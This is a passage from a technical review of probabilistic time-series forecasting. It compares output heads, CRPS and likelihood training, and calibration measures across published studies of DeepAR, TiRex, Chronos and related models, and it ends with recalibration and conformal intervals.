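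Simulated data make it possible to compare a forecast with the true distribution. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Spline Quantile Function RNNs* showed that SQF-RNN could recover a mixture of three normal distributions. Gouttes and colleagues ran a similar test to compare IQN-RNN with SQF-RNN, using the mixture from the battery example, with narrow peaks at −3, 0 and 3. They generated 10,000 series of 48 values, trained each network five times for 20 epochs (rounds of training), and forecast the next two values from the previous 15. Both networks had the same recurrent part and training settings.

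Each simulated value was independent of the ones before it, so the hidden state held nothing useful. The test therefore shows which distribution shapes a head can produce, but not whether it can change the shape when the history changes.

IQN-RNN had an average CRPS of 0.776 and SQF-RNN 0.780. The true distribution has an expected CRPS of 1.34, so these figures must be on a different scale. They are consistent with the normalised quantile loss averaged over the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, on which the true distribution would score 0.765. If that reading is right, both networks came within 2% of the best possible score.

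But a much cruder forecast would have done so too. The single normal distribution that fits the mixture best by CRPS scores 0.779 on the same scale, even though it has one peak and the mixture has three. The MSIS for a 95% interval distinguishes the forecasts better. The table's figures for the true distribution and the single normal are calculated from the mixture's formula.

| Forecast | Average quantile loss, nine levels | MSIS |
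|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.765 | 2.8 |
| IQN-RNN | 0.776 | 3.0 |
| SQF-RNN, 50 pieces | 0.780 | 3.2 |
| Best single normal by CRPS | 0.779 | 3.8 |

Both networks clearly beat the single normal on the MSIS, and IQN-RNN beat the spline by 6%. The 0.004 gap in CRPS is too small to support a ranking unless we know how much the results varied across the five training runs.

Park and colleagues also fitted a distribution with three peaks, using incremental quantile functions with 5 and 20 knots, and the 20-knot version came closer to the true distribution. Five knots are too few because the forecast can miss the gaps between the peaks even when all five quantiles are exactly right. For the mixture above, with knots at levels 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, the head interpolates linearly from −3.17 at level 0.1 to 0 at level 0.5. This puts 13% of the probability between −2 and −1, where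 the true distribution has 0.4%.

### Spline against Student-t in 2019

Gasthaus and colleagues compared the spline with DeepAR's Student-t head on real data. The two had nearly equal mean quantile losses on electricity use and road traffic, but differed elsewhere.

| Dataset and measure | Spline | Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, mean quantile loss | 0.252 | 0.275 |
| Retail margins, mean quantile loss | 0.318 | 0.347 |
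| Retail margins, MSIS | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Electricity, MSIS | 10.2 | 7.8 |

The spline's mean quantile loss was 8% lower than the Student-t's on both page views and retail margins, and its MSIS on retail margins was about half the Student-t's. On electricity, however, its MSIS was 31% higher. A spline has little data for fitting the ends of a wide interval, since few outcomes fall there. A Student-t uses the same three parameters for the middle and both tails, so every outcome helps to place the ends. This improves the intervals only if the data roughly fit a Student-t, as they may on electricity.

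### IQN-RNN joins the comparison in 2021

Gouttes and colleagues compared spline, Student-t and their own implicit output heads on the same recurrent network, which had three layers of 64 GRU cells (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM). For Wikipedia page views, which are counts, they added a negative binomial head. The columns for quantile levels 0.5 and 0.9 give the normalised quantile loss.

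| Dataset | Head | CRPS | Level 0.5 | Level 0.9 | MSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Spline | 0.078 | 0.097 | 0.044 | 8.66 |
| Electricity | Student-t | 0.062 | 0.078 | 0.046 | 6.79 |
| Electricity | Implicit | 0.060 | 0.074 | 0.040 | 8.74 |
| Traffic | Spline | 0.153 | 0.186 | 0.117 | 8.40 |
| Traffic | Student-t | 0.172 | 0.216 | 0.117 | 8.03 |
| Traffic | Implicit | 0.139 | 0.168 | 0.117 | 7.11 |
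| Wikipedia | Spline | 0.283 | 0.328 | 0.321 | 23.71 |
| Wikipedia | Student-t | 0.235 | 0.270 | 0.267 | 23.77 |
| Wikipedia | Negative binomial | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.526 | 46.79 |
| Wikipedia | Implicit | 0.207 | 0.241 | 0.238 | 19.61 |

The implicit head has the lowest CRPS on all three datasets, beating the Student-t by 3% on electricity, 19% on traffic and 12% on Wikipedia. On traffic, all three heads have the same quantile loss at level 0.9, so the implicit head's advantage there comes from other quantiles. The Student-t has the best MSIS on electricity, 22% below the spline's. Two studies have now found the Student-t best on this measure, which makes that finding more credible than most of the others.

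The spline and the implicit head both train on the CRPS, yet the implicit head's score is 23% lower on electricity and 27% lower on Wikipedia. The choice between likelihood and CRPS therefore cannot explain all the differences in the table, and how easily a head trains also matters.

The negative binomial result suggests that data type alone is a poor basis for choosing a distribution family. Page views are whole numbers, but the negative binomial's CRPS was almost twice that of the Student-t, which allows fractions and negative values. Page views can jump a hundredfold when a topic is in the news, and the Student-t's heavier tails may suit such jumps better.

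### Why the order changed

The two studies rank the spline and the Student-t differently on the Wikipedia data. In 2019 the spline scored 0.252 and the Student-t 0.275, where lower is better. In 2021 the spline scored 0.283 and the Student-t 0.235. Gouttes and colleagues attribute all differences from the original publications to the number of training epochs. They trained every network for ten epochs of 120 batches, or 1,200 weight updates, and used recommended settings without tuning them for any head.

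Short training could well hurt the spline. With 50 pieces, it outputs 101 numbers at each step, compared with three for the Student-t, and Park and colleagues found movable knots hard to optimise. But the Student-t's score improved by 15% between the two studies, which less training would explain only if the earlier network had trained long enough to overfit.

The two studies also used different data. The 2019 study covered 370 electricity customers, 963 traffic lanes and 9,013 Wikipedia pages, while the 2021 study covered 321, 862 and 9,535 respectively. The 2021 network used GRU cells instead of LSTM cells and lacked the embeddings that let the earlier network learn something specific to each series. Any of these differences could shift the scores, and some could favour one head over another.

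Exponential smoothing could have shown how much of the change came from the data, since its forecasts do not depend on random weights or the number of epochs. Both papers report scores for it, and the scores are identical on all three datasets. A new calculation on different collections of series would be unlikely to produce identical scores, so the 2021 figures were probably copied from the earlier paper. They therefore cannot show the effect of the change in data, and they are not a fair baseline for the other 2021 results.

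Chance may account for part of the disagreement. Park and colleagues trained a spline head on DeepAR's network four times on electricity data, and its mean quantile loss averaged 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.008. If the 2021 networks varied as much, the gap of 0.016 between the spline and Student-t heads on electricity would be less than twice the typical difference between two single runs, and the gap of 0.002 between the Student-t and implicit heads would be too small to rank them. Traffic scores varied much less, with standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.004 for three of the four heads that Park and colleagues tested, so the spline's lead of 0.019 over the Student-t on traffic is harder to attribute to chance.

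### Four heads on DeepAR's network

In the appendix of their paper on incremental quantile functions, Park and colleagues tested four output heads on DeepAR's recurrent network. They used data from the same 321 electricity customers and 862 traffic lanes as the 2021 study. The table gives their results, averaged over four training runs.

| Dataset | Head | Level 0.5 | Level 0.9 | Level 0.995 | MSIS, 90% interval | MSIS, 98% interval |
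|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Gaussian | 0.082 | 0.047 | 0.010 | 5.7 | 10.3 |
| Electricity | Spline | 0.084 | 0.046 | 0.008 | 6.4 | 12.5 |
| Electricity | IQF | 0.073 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 6.2 | 15.9 |
| Electricity | ISQF | 0.081 | 0.049 | 0.012 | 6.3 | 14.4 |
| Traffic | Gaussian | 0.176 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 5.6 | 10.9 |
| Traffic | Spline | 0.157 | 0.105 | 0.032 | 4.9 | 12.0 |
| Traffic | IQF | 0.171 | 0.107 | 0.034 | 5.2 | 12.6 |
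| Traffic | ISQF | 0.154 | 0.103 | 0.035 | 5.1 | 12.6 |

On traffic, the flexible heads forecast most of the distribution better than the Gaussian. The spline's loss is 11% lower at the median and 15% lower at level 0.9. At level 0.995, the Gaussian does better than the flexible heads, and it also has the best MSIS for the 98% interval on both datasets. This agrees with the theoretical result that the CRPS penalizes errors in the tails only weakly. Park and colleagues added exponential tails to the incremental heads to improve extreme quantiles, but on traffic at level 0.995, neither incremental head beats the plain spline, which has no tails.

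The heads are hard to distinguish on the electricity dataset. Their mean quantile losses range from 0.048 to 0.055, with standard deviations between 0.005 and 0.010.

That mean is also a strange substitute for the CRPS. In all eight rows it equals, to within rounding, the average of the losses at levels 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.995. If it is that average, a head's accuracy in the lower half of the forecast distribution had no effect on its summary score. The nine-level average in the 2021 study weights the two halves equally, so the summary scores from the two papers are not comparable.

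Losses at a single quantile level can be compared across the two studies if both used the same test periods. At the median on traffic, Gouttes and colleagues (2021) reported a loss of 0.186 for the spline head and 0.168 for the implicit head, which won their comparison. Park and colleagues reported 0.157 for the same spline head, better than the implicit head's published score. Since the head is the same, the difference between its two scores comes from training or testing.

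Changing the rest of the network had an even larger effect. In their main experiments, Park and colleagues put the same heads on MQ-CNN, the convolutional counterpart of MQ-RNN, with the GluonTS library's default settings. The table compares losses at the median.

| Head | Electricity, DeepAR | Electricity, MQ-CNN | Traffic, DeepAR | Traffic, MQ-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.082 | 0.234 | 0.176 | 0.299 |
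| Spline | 0.084 | 0.506 | 0.157 | 0.331 |
| IQF | 0.073 | 0.120 | 0.171 | 2.046 |
| ISQF | 0.081 | 0.378 | 0.154 | 0.355 |

On DeepAR's network, the worst head's loss is about 15% above the best head's on both datasets. Moving a head from DeepAR's network to MQ-CNN multiplies its loss by 1.6 to 12. The ranking also changes. On traffic, the Gaussian head is the worst of the four with DeepAR and the best with MQ-CNN. The best head may therefore depend on the network, at least when the settings are not tuned for each combination. The default settings came from tuning MQ-CNN with a plain quantile head, which gives that head an advantage in the main experiments.

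On the traffic dataset, the plain quantile head did worse than a forecast of zero at every level. Its loss averaged over five quantile levels was 1.48, while the zero forecast would have scored exactly 1. With the plain head, 42% of neighbouring quantiles crossed, but preventing crossings did not fix the forecasts, since the IQF head, whose quantiles cannot cross, scored only slightly better at 1.31.

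Some of ISQF's successes on MQ-CNN also look doubtful. On Wikipedia its mean loss is 0.051, far below the next best head's 0.135, but the standard deviation is 0.089. Four runs would give these figures if three had been averaged in as zero, which no real forecast of page views would score, and the fourth had scored about 0.204, which is worse than three of the other four heads. The reported standard deviation of the MSIS is 0.0, as if only one run had counted. ISQF's narrow win on the daily series of the M4 competition is likewise consistent with one of four runs being counted as zero. Park and colleagues do not mention failed runs, so this is an inference from the numbers, but it is a good reason not to rely on those two wins.

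### One head, two losses

*Noise Titration* (Wang, 2026) keeps the same head and changes only the loss, which none of the experiments above does. Its network, Fern, is not recurrent. It forecasts a block of future steps together as a multivariate normal distribution, with a variance for each step and a covariance for each pair of steps. Wang compared training on the CRPS with training on the likelihood, using simulated physical and statistical systems. Some were chaotic, such as the Lorenz model of atmospheric convection, and others were driven by random noise.

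CRPS training gave the lower CRPS in 15 of 16 combinations of system and horizon. The table shows five of them.

| System and horizon | CRPS after CRPS training | CRPS after likelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, 64 steps | 0.371 | 0.555 |
| Lorenz, 192 steps | 0.783 | 1.471 |
| Rössler (chaotic), 192 steps | 0.078 | 0.071 |
| Double well (random), 192 steps | 0.123 | 0.144 |
| Seasonal autoregression, 192 steps | 0.132 | 0.134 |

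Training on the CRPS lowered the CRPS, as expected, and also gave the lower squared error in 15 of the 16 cases, although neither model was trained on squared error. On the Lorenz system at 192 steps, the squared error was 5.9 with CRPS training and 11.6 with the other loss. CRPS training therefore improved the centre of the forecast as well as its spread.

One possible reason is that a large predicted standard deviation weakens the gradient for the mean more under the likelihood than under the CRPS. A network that still forecasts a chaotic system badly has to predict a large standard deviation, so it would learn the system's motion more slowly under the likelihood. This would also explain why the gap is largest on chaotic systems, where there is the most structure to learn, and almost disappears on the seasonal series.

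The comparison is flawed because Wang drew 96 samples to evaluate the CRPS-trained version but only 32 for the likelihood-trained one. With the usual formula, 32 draws overestimate the CRPS of a normal forecast by about 3% and 96 draws by about 1%. That difference could account for the whole gap on the seasonal series, but not for the gap on Lorenz. In a separate set of runs without this flaw, Wang trained a likelihood version without covariances, using the same numbers of draws as the CRPS version. CRPS training still scored better in 23 of 28 cases.

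Wang reports that CRPS training produced this gain but left the covariance structure uncalibrated. This is expected, since the CRPS scores each step separately, so training on it does not correct errors in the correlation between steps. For example, if two future steps each have variance 1 and their true correlation is 0.9, a forecast that treats them as independent but is otherwise correct gets the same CRPS as the correct forecast, while its expected joint log score is worse by 0.83. Wang gives calibration figures only for the likelihood-trained version, so the size of the miscalibration is unknown.

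An autoregressive recurrent network would not have this problem, because it models each step given the previous values and does not output a covariance matrix. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the two losses affect single steps than of how they would affect DeepAR's sample paths.

### Sales data from outside the benchmarks

Nearly all of these comparisons include the electricity and traffic datasets, which follow strong daily and weekly cycles. In *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting*, Jung, Kwak and colleagues (2020) argue that results on such regular data can make new models look better than they are. They measured how evenly the variation in each series is spread over fast and slow cycles. In each public dataset, the series cluster around one typical value of this measure, while daily sales from 6,032 shops on their company's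 e-commerce site cover a much wider range. By the same kind of measure, the shops' sales are harder to forecast than traffic or electricity but easier than Wikipedia page views.

The models forecast the next seven days on ten separate splits of this dataset. The hyperparameter search for DeepAR covered 72 combinations of settings, including Gaussian and negative binomial heads, and the search was just as wide for most of its rivals. The quantile loss in the table is the average of the losses at levels 0.1 and 0.9.

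| Model | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute percentage error | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 72.2 | 26.7% | – |
| Linear regression | 73.2 | 30.0% | – |
| DeepAR | 76.7 | 28.4% | 0.132 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 79.1 | 31.8% | 0.165 |
| Moving average | 79.3 | 34.8% | – |

DeepAR had the lowest quantile loss of the four probabilistic models, 20% below seasonal ARIMA's. Its point forecasts were less accurate than those of a simple feed-forward network on both measures, and less accurate than those of linear regression on squared error. A distributional forecast can therefore be the best available for setting stock levels even when its central estimate is worse than a much simpler model's.

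Jung and colleagues also found that DeepAR's accuracy depended heavily on scaling the series and changed erratically with the choice of past values given as extra inputs. This sensitivity makes small differences between heads hard to reproduce, because two teams that choose different inputs can rank the heads differently.

Two features of their study limit the criticism of DeepAR. They removed every shop that had a day without sales since the start of 2019, which excludes the slow sellers that the negative binomial head was meant for. They also report each model's best average on each measure, so a model's figures in different columns can come from different settings, and all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

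Jung and colleagues end by asking for more research on how to choose the output distribution. They write that studies of probabilistic forecasting often assume a Gaussian, and that a better-suited distribution might also improve the point forecasts. Later comparisons by Gouttes and colleagues and by Park and colleagues address part of that request, but they mostly use the regular datasets that Jung and colleagues had criticised.

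### GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

Current leaderboards cover far more kinds of data. GIFT-Eval tests forecasters across many fields, sampling frequencies and horizons. The 100 tasks in fev-bench also test how well a model uses covariates. Podest and colleagues evaluated TiRex-2 on both benchmarks. TiRex-2 is the pretrained recurrent model with 99 quantile levels.

On fev-bench, TiRex-2 has a skill score of 45.5, so its scaled quantile loss is about 45.5% lower than that of a naive forecast that repeats the previous season. Chronos-2, a pretrained transformer with more than twice as many active parameters on average, scores 1.8 points higher. In direct comparisons, TiRex-2 beats Chronos-2 on 51% of tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 60%. It wins at least 65% of tasks against each of the other models.

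TiRex-2 has a CRPS of about 0.478 on GIFT-Eval. It beats a version of Chronos-2 trained only on synthetic data, and so on none of the benchmark's series. The standard Chronos-2 was trained partly on GIFT-Eval's own training data, and TiRex-2 also beats that version after training on a matching collection.

These comparisons exclude DeepAR because they cover only zero-shot models, which forecast a dataset without having trained on it, whereas DeepAR has to be trained on each new collection of series. A recurrent network with a quantile loss ranks near the top of both tests, but neither test compares it directly with a recurrent network trained by maximum likelihood.

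The closest substitute on fev-bench is Toto 1.0, a transformer whose head outputs a mixture of Student-t distributions. TiRex-2 beats it, but the two models also differ in architecture, size, training data and use of covariates. Experiments on TiRex-2 itself show how much such differences can matter. Podest and colleagues retrained it with one component removed at a time, always on the pinball loss:

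| Change to TiRex-2 | Change in fev-bench skill score |
|---|---|
| Remove attention between series and covariates | −9.7 |
| Let covariates read the target series | −4.4 |
| Withhold known future covariates | −1.9 |
| Remove one of six kinds of synthetic training data | −2.1 to −3.0 |
| Use only sLSTM blocks | −0.3 |

Leaving out one kind of synthetic data worsens the result by more than the 1.8 points that separate TiRex-2 from Chronos-2. Two models with identical heads and losses could therefore differ by that much on the leaderboard because of their training data alone.

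The scoring also favours TiRex-2 over likelihood-trained models, because both leaderboards rank probabilistic forecasts by quantile loss or CRPS, which is close to what TiRex-2 minimises in training. A likelihood-trained model might do better on the log score, but that score requires a density, so it can't be computed for a model that outputs only quantiles.

Isolating the effect of the loss would require training the same model on the same data with a parametric head. This is practical for TiRex-2 because its pretraining is short. Podest and colleagues repeated their architecture experiments with up to six random seeds, and the full model's skill score varied by only 0.15 points across seeds, so even a small effect of the loss would be detectable.

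## Calibration and sharpness measured separately

GIFT-Eval and fev-bench rank forecasters by CRPS or quantile loss, and a forecaster can score better than another on either measure while being less well calibrated. The earlier simulation with the ideal and climatological forecasters shows this if we add a third forecaster that knows $\mu_t$ but forecasts half the correct standard deviation. Its expected CRPS is 0.61, much better than the climatological forecaster's 0.80, but its 80% intervals contain only 48% of outcomes, while the climatological forecaster's contain exactly 80%. The third forecaster scores better because knowing $\mu_t$ improves its CRPS by more than the wrong standard deviation worsens it.

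Adler and colleagues compared seven forecasters on blood glucose readings from 16 people, and the one with the lowest weighted quantile loss, ARIMA, was the worst calibrated. Its loss was 56.26, against 56.56 for the recurrent TiRex, but its calibration error (PCE) was 0.141, against 0.031 for TiRex, the best calibrated of the seven. ARIMA's intervals were also more than twice as wide as TiRex's. The loss mostly followed the accuracy of the median, on which ARIMA came second. Across the individual series within a dataset, quantile loss was often highly correlated with median error, but PCE was not.

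The same thing happened with daily crime reports in New York, where N-BEATS, a non-recurrent network that the researchers trained on each dataset, had the lowest quantile loss but a PCE of 0.103, compared with 0.021 for TiRex.

### Five pretrained forecasters

In this October 2025 study, Adler and colleagues tested whether pretrained forecasters are calibrated, not just whether they score well. They used TiRex and four transformers (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0 and YingLong) without further training. All five output quantiles. ARIMA and N-BEATS served as baselines. Each model forecast 64 steps ahead from many starting points in six datasets: hourly counts of online reviews, daily shop sales, glucose levels, heart rates during meditation, daily crime reports and monthly patent filings. The table gives the PCE over the nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

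| Dataset | TiRex | Four transformers | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.012 | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Shop sales | 0.031 | 0.033–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Glucose | 0.031 | 0.033–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate | 0.048 | 0.051–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| Crime | 0.021 | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Patents | 0.192 | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

TiRex has or ties for the lowest PCE on four of the six datasets, so a recurrent network can be as well calibrated as a transformer. The differences among the five pretrained models are small, and Adler and colleagues name no winner. They also found no general tendency towards overconfidence, which is common in image classifiers and language models. On the patents dataset, however, every model was overconfident. The baselines were underconfident almost everywhere else.

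However, ARIMA's results look suspicious. The study included two synthetic series on which ARIMA should be nearly perfect, one of them pure noise from a standard normal distribution. On that series, ARIMA's intervals were 2.03 times as wide as they should have been, and their coverage was 24 percentage points too high on average. A normal forecast with twice the right standard deviation would have coverage 25 points too high. On the other synthetic series, the excess was also 24 points. A factor-of-two mistake in converting ARIMA's output into quantiles would explain all of this, and the table would then exaggerate ARIMA's miscalibration. The glucose example would still hold, because the quantile loss ranked a forecaster with badly miscalibrated quantiles first, regardless of what caused the miscalibration.

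### New heads on frozen networks

To isolate the effect of the output head, Adler and colleagues froze the weights of the five networks, stored their internal vectors, and trained new heads on those vectors. One head output a normal distribution, another a Student-t, and a third a mixture of a normal, a Student-t, a log-normal and a Laplace distribution. As a control, they also retrained a quantile head on the same data. It forecast as well as the original, so the new training data had not made the forecasts worse.

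The quantile, Student-t and mixture heads had very similar calibration error (PCE) on all six datasets. The Gaussian head was consistently underconfident and in most cases had a higher PCE than the others. Its median forecasts were nearly as accurate as theirs, so the problem was mainly the spread of its forecasts. Two additional heads, a mixture of five normals and a mixture of five Student-t distributions, were also well calibrated, which shows that the Gaussian head's poor calibration came from using only one normal distribution.

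Adler and colleagues suggest that a single normal distribution is not flexible enough. This explanation fits the fact that rare outliers make a normal distribution too wide when it is fitted by maximum likelihood. The result also agrees with Gebetsberger and colleagues' weather regressions, in which fitting by maximum likelihood and by CRPS gave almost the same forecasts once a Student-t distribution replaced the normal.

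This is the most direct evidence so far on whether likelihoods or quantiles give better calibration, and it favours neither. It covers only the output head, though, because all five networks had learned their internal vectors with quantile outputs. A network trained on a likelihood from the start might learn different vectors. The quantile levels also extend only from 0.1 to 0.9, and there is little reason to expect a Student-t head and a quantile head to differ at those limits.

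### Errors that cancel between steps

The PCE in this study pools all 64 steps of the horizon, which can hide errors. Suppose a shop forecasts demand for two days. The outcome has mean 0 on both days, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 2 on the second. The shop uses a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.48 for both.

| | First day | Second day | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
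| Outcomes below the 0.1-quantile | 2.9% | 17.1% | 10.0% |
| Outcomes below the 0.9-quantile | 97.1% | 82.9% | 90.0% |
| Outcomes inside the 80% interval | 94.2% | 65.7% | 80.0% |

On the second day, demand falls outside the forecast's 80% interval a third of the time, yet pooled over both days the forecast appears perfectly calibrated at these levels. It also appears sharper, because its intervals have an average width of 3.79, slightly narrower than the 3.84 of the correct intervals. Its expected CRPS is only 3% worse than that of the true distributions.

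*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), from November, defines stricter measures to catch such errors. Write $p_h(\alpha)$ for the probability that the outcome at step $h$ is at most its forecast $\alpha$-quantile $\hat q_h^{\,\alpha}$. The pooled and per-step errors are

$$\mathrm{PCE}_{\text{pool}}=\frac1{|A|}\sum_{\alpha\in A}\left|\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^Hp_h(\alpha)-\alpha\right|,\qquad \mathrm{PCE}_{\text{avg}}=\frac1{|A|H}\sum_{\alpha\in A}\sum_{h=1}^H\left|p_h(\alpha)-\alpha\right|.$$

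In the example, with levels 0.1 and 0.9, the pooled error is 0 and the per-step error is 0.071.

Errors can also cancel within a single step. If outcomes fall below the 0.9-quantile 80% of the time when that quantile is high and 100% of the time when it is low, with both cases equally common, the average is a perfect 90%. The paper therefore also measures calibration conditional on the forecast quantile's own value:

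$$\mathrm{QCE}_{\text{avg}}=\frac1{|A|H}\sum_{\alpha\in A}\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E\left|P\left(Y_h\le\hat q_h^{\,\alpha}\mid\hat q_h^{\,\alpha}\right)-\alpha\right|.$$

For every forecaster,

$$\mathrm{PCE}_{\text{pool}}\le\mathrm{PCE}_{\text{avg}}\le\mathrm{QCE}_{\text{avg}}.$$

Both inequalities hold because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. The pooled error averages over steps before taking absolute values, so excess coverage at one step can offset a shortfall at another. The per-step error prevents this cancellation but still lets coverage errors on high forecasts offset those on low forecasts. The conditional error prevents both.

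A low conditional error is much harder to achieve. The climatological forecaster still achieves it, because its quantiles never change and conditioning on them has no effect.

### Fourteen models on 55 dataset configurations

The November evaluation applied these measures to 14 pretrained models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval and grouped the models by output. Parametric models output the parameters of a density, and discretised ones output probabilities for ranges of values. One generative model, Sundial, produces only samples. The group figures below are plain averages of the individual models' results.

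| Output | Models | Pooled error | Per-step error | Quantile-conditioned error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric density | 5 | 0.052 | 0.082 | 0.123 |
| Quantiles | 5 | 0.058 | 0.087 | 0.121 |
| – of which TiRex | 1 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Discretised | 3 | 0.090 | 0.112 | 0.140 |
| Generative | 1 | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

Parametric and quantile models score almost the same on all three measures, which agrees with Adler and colleagues' head experiment. This comparison is a weak test of output type alone, because all five parametric models belong to the Moirai family and use mixtures. TiRex has the lowest quantile-conditioned error of the 14 models. Sundial is badly overconfident, with only 40% of outcomes falling inside its 80% intervals.

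The per-step error exceeded the pooled error in 98% of model–dataset pairs, by 40% on average. Part of any such gap is noise, because coverage at a single step is estimated from fewer outcomes and even a perfect forecaster would show some error. Resampling whole series showed that 82% of the gaps between pooled and per-step error, and 65% of those between per-step and conditional error, were larger than chance would explain. About half of TiRex's conditional gap was noise.

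Pooling calibration error across forecast steps can hide large errors at individual steps. When the smallest Moirai model forecast hourly traffic speed in Seattle, its pooled error was 0.008, close to perfect, but its per-step error was 0.098. Coverage varied with the time of day, and errors of up to 38 percentage points cancelled out over the 48-hour forecast.

The same model's errors on air pollution depended on its forecast. When it predicted a peak, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1-quantile. TiRex showed a milder version of this pattern on weekly electricity use. Among its highest forecasts, 12% of outcomes fell below the 0.1-quantile and 4% above the 0.9-quantile. Among its lowest forecasts, the shares were 6% and 11%. In forecasts like these, the high ones are too high and the low ones too low.

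Data with many zeros distort all these measures. If an item sells nothing in 70% of weeks, its true median is zero, and 70% of outcomes are at or below it. Even a perfect forecaster then has a calibration error of 0.2 at the median. In the car parts dataset, 79% of values are zero, so a high PCE there does not prove that the forecast is bad.

### Coverage next to width

A forecaster can increase its coverage by widening its intervals, so coverage should be read alongside interval width. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) reports both for 24 forecasting configurations on the daily electricity use of 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. The forecasts start from 48 dates over about a year. The table covers the first seven days of each forecast and includes DeepAR with a Student-t head, trained from scratch on these homes. The last column is a rough estimate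 of how wide each model's intervals would be if they were rescaled to cover 80% of outcomes, assuming normal errors.

| Model | Coverage of 80% interval | Width (kWh) | Scaled CRPS | Width at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 78% | 16.7 | 0.528 | 17.4 |
| TimesFM-2.5 (pretrained) | 81% | 17.6 | 0.529 | 17.2 |
| Exponential smoothing | 82% | 18.9 | 0.543 | 18.1 |
| N-HiTS (quantile network) | 82% | 19.2 | 0.545 | 18.4 |
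| ARIMA | 82% | 18.7 | 0.546 | 17.9 |
| DeepAR | 75% | 16.6 | 0.553 | 18.5 |
| PatchTST (quantile network) | 76% | 17.2 | 0.560 | 18.8 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 74% | 16.7 | 0.564 | 19.0 |
| Seasonal naive | 86% | 25.7 | 0.696 | 22.3 |

DeepAR has the narrowest intervals in the table, but partly because they contain too few outcomes. At equal coverage they would be wider than those of ARIMA and exponential smoothing. Chronos-2's intervals are almost as narrow as DeepAR's and contain more outcomes, so they must be better positioned. ARIMA is close to calibrated here, which strengthens the suspicion that its extreme underconfidence in Adler and colleagues' study came from a mistake.

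The models differ in architecture and training data as well as in their output heads, so the table does not show which head is best. The loss alone does not explain DeepAR's low coverage, however. PatchTST and N-HiTS were both trained on the pinball loss, yet PatchTST was almost as overconfident as DeepAR, while N-HiTS's intervals covered slightly too many observations.

### Relabelling the quantiles

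A forecaster can often correct miscalibration after training without changing the network. Suppose only 84% of recent outcomes fell below the forecast 0.9-quantile, while 90% fell below the forecast 0.95-quantile. The forecaster then reports the network's 0.95-quantile as the 0.9-quantile in future forecasts. Isotonic recalibration does this for all levels together by fitting a non-decreasing map from stated levels to observed coverage, so the corrected quantiles stay in order.

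The November evaluation fitted such maps on the earliest 20% of forecast windows and tested them on the later ones, for the 42 dataset configurations with enough windows. Averaged over models, isotonic recalibration cut the pooled error by 37%, the per-step error by 19% and the quantile-conditioned error by 15%. The per-step error fell in 62% of model–dataset pairs.

The models with large errors common to all steps gained most from recalibration. The pooled error of one Chronos-T5 model fell by 62%. TiRex's pooled error fell by only 16%, and its per-step error by 5%. A team whose forecaster is already well calibrated should therefore check on later data whether recalibration helps.

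Changes over time partly explain the disappointing results. With calibration windows drawn at random from the whole period, the pooled error fell by 67% and the per-step error improved in 80% of pairs. Such sampling is not possible in real forecasting, where only past data are available for calibration.

A single map for the whole horizon also has a limit that more data cannot remove. It moves the coverage of every step in the same direction, so it cannot narrow the first day's intervals and widen the second day's. The paper proves that the per-step error after any such relabelling is at least

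$$\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{PCE}_{\text{avg}}-\mathrm{PCE}_{\text{pool}}\right),$$

where both errors are those of the original forecast. In the two-day example this floor is 0.036. The best single map there widens both intervals until the second day is right, which reduces the per-step error from 0.071 to 0.047 but raises the pooled error from 0 to 0.047. On the Seattle traffic data, recalibration increased the later per-step error from 0.105 to 0.117. A separate map for each step would avoid the limit but needs enough past forecasts at every step.

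Recalibrating intervals that are too narrow improves their coverage but makes them wider. Chronos-2's 90% intervals for another Seattle traffic series covered 77% of later outcomes, and recalibration raised this to 91%. The corrected intervals ran from the network's 0.021-quantile to its 0.975-quantile instead of from 0.05 to 0.95, which makes them about a fifth wider for a normal forecast. Correcting an underconfident Gaussian head, by contrast, makes its intervals narrower and brings their coverage closer to the nominal level.

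The choice of recalibration method matters at levels outside the range used for fitting. In the evaluation, isotonic maps fitted only on levels from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the coverage error at level 0.01 from 0.077 to 0.103. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth two-parameter curve, reduced it to 0.039.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal methods build intervals from a model's past errors and need no distribution from the network at all. In the split version, the forecaster sets aside $n$ past cases that the model did not train on, sorts the absolute errors and uses one of them as the half-width of the next interval. If the past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next error is no larger than the $k$-th smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$. Choosing

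$$k=\left\lceil(n+1)(1-a)\right\rceil$$

therefore guarantees coverage of at least $1-a$, whatever the distribution of the errors, provided $k\le n$.

Neupane used intervals of this kind for the tree models, and they covered only 73 to 74% of outcomes instead of 80%. Small samples could explain the shortfall, because the study estimated a separate half-width for each home and each number of days ahead from eight past forecasts. The usual interpolated 80% quantile of eight errors lies between the sixth and seventh smallest, which gives an expected coverage of about 73%. The formula above would have set the half-width to the largest of the eight errors, with an expected coverage of 89%. With so few errors, the intervals either miss too often or are wider than necessary. Pooling scaled errors across homes would give a finer choice of widths, but might treat predictable and erratic homes alike.

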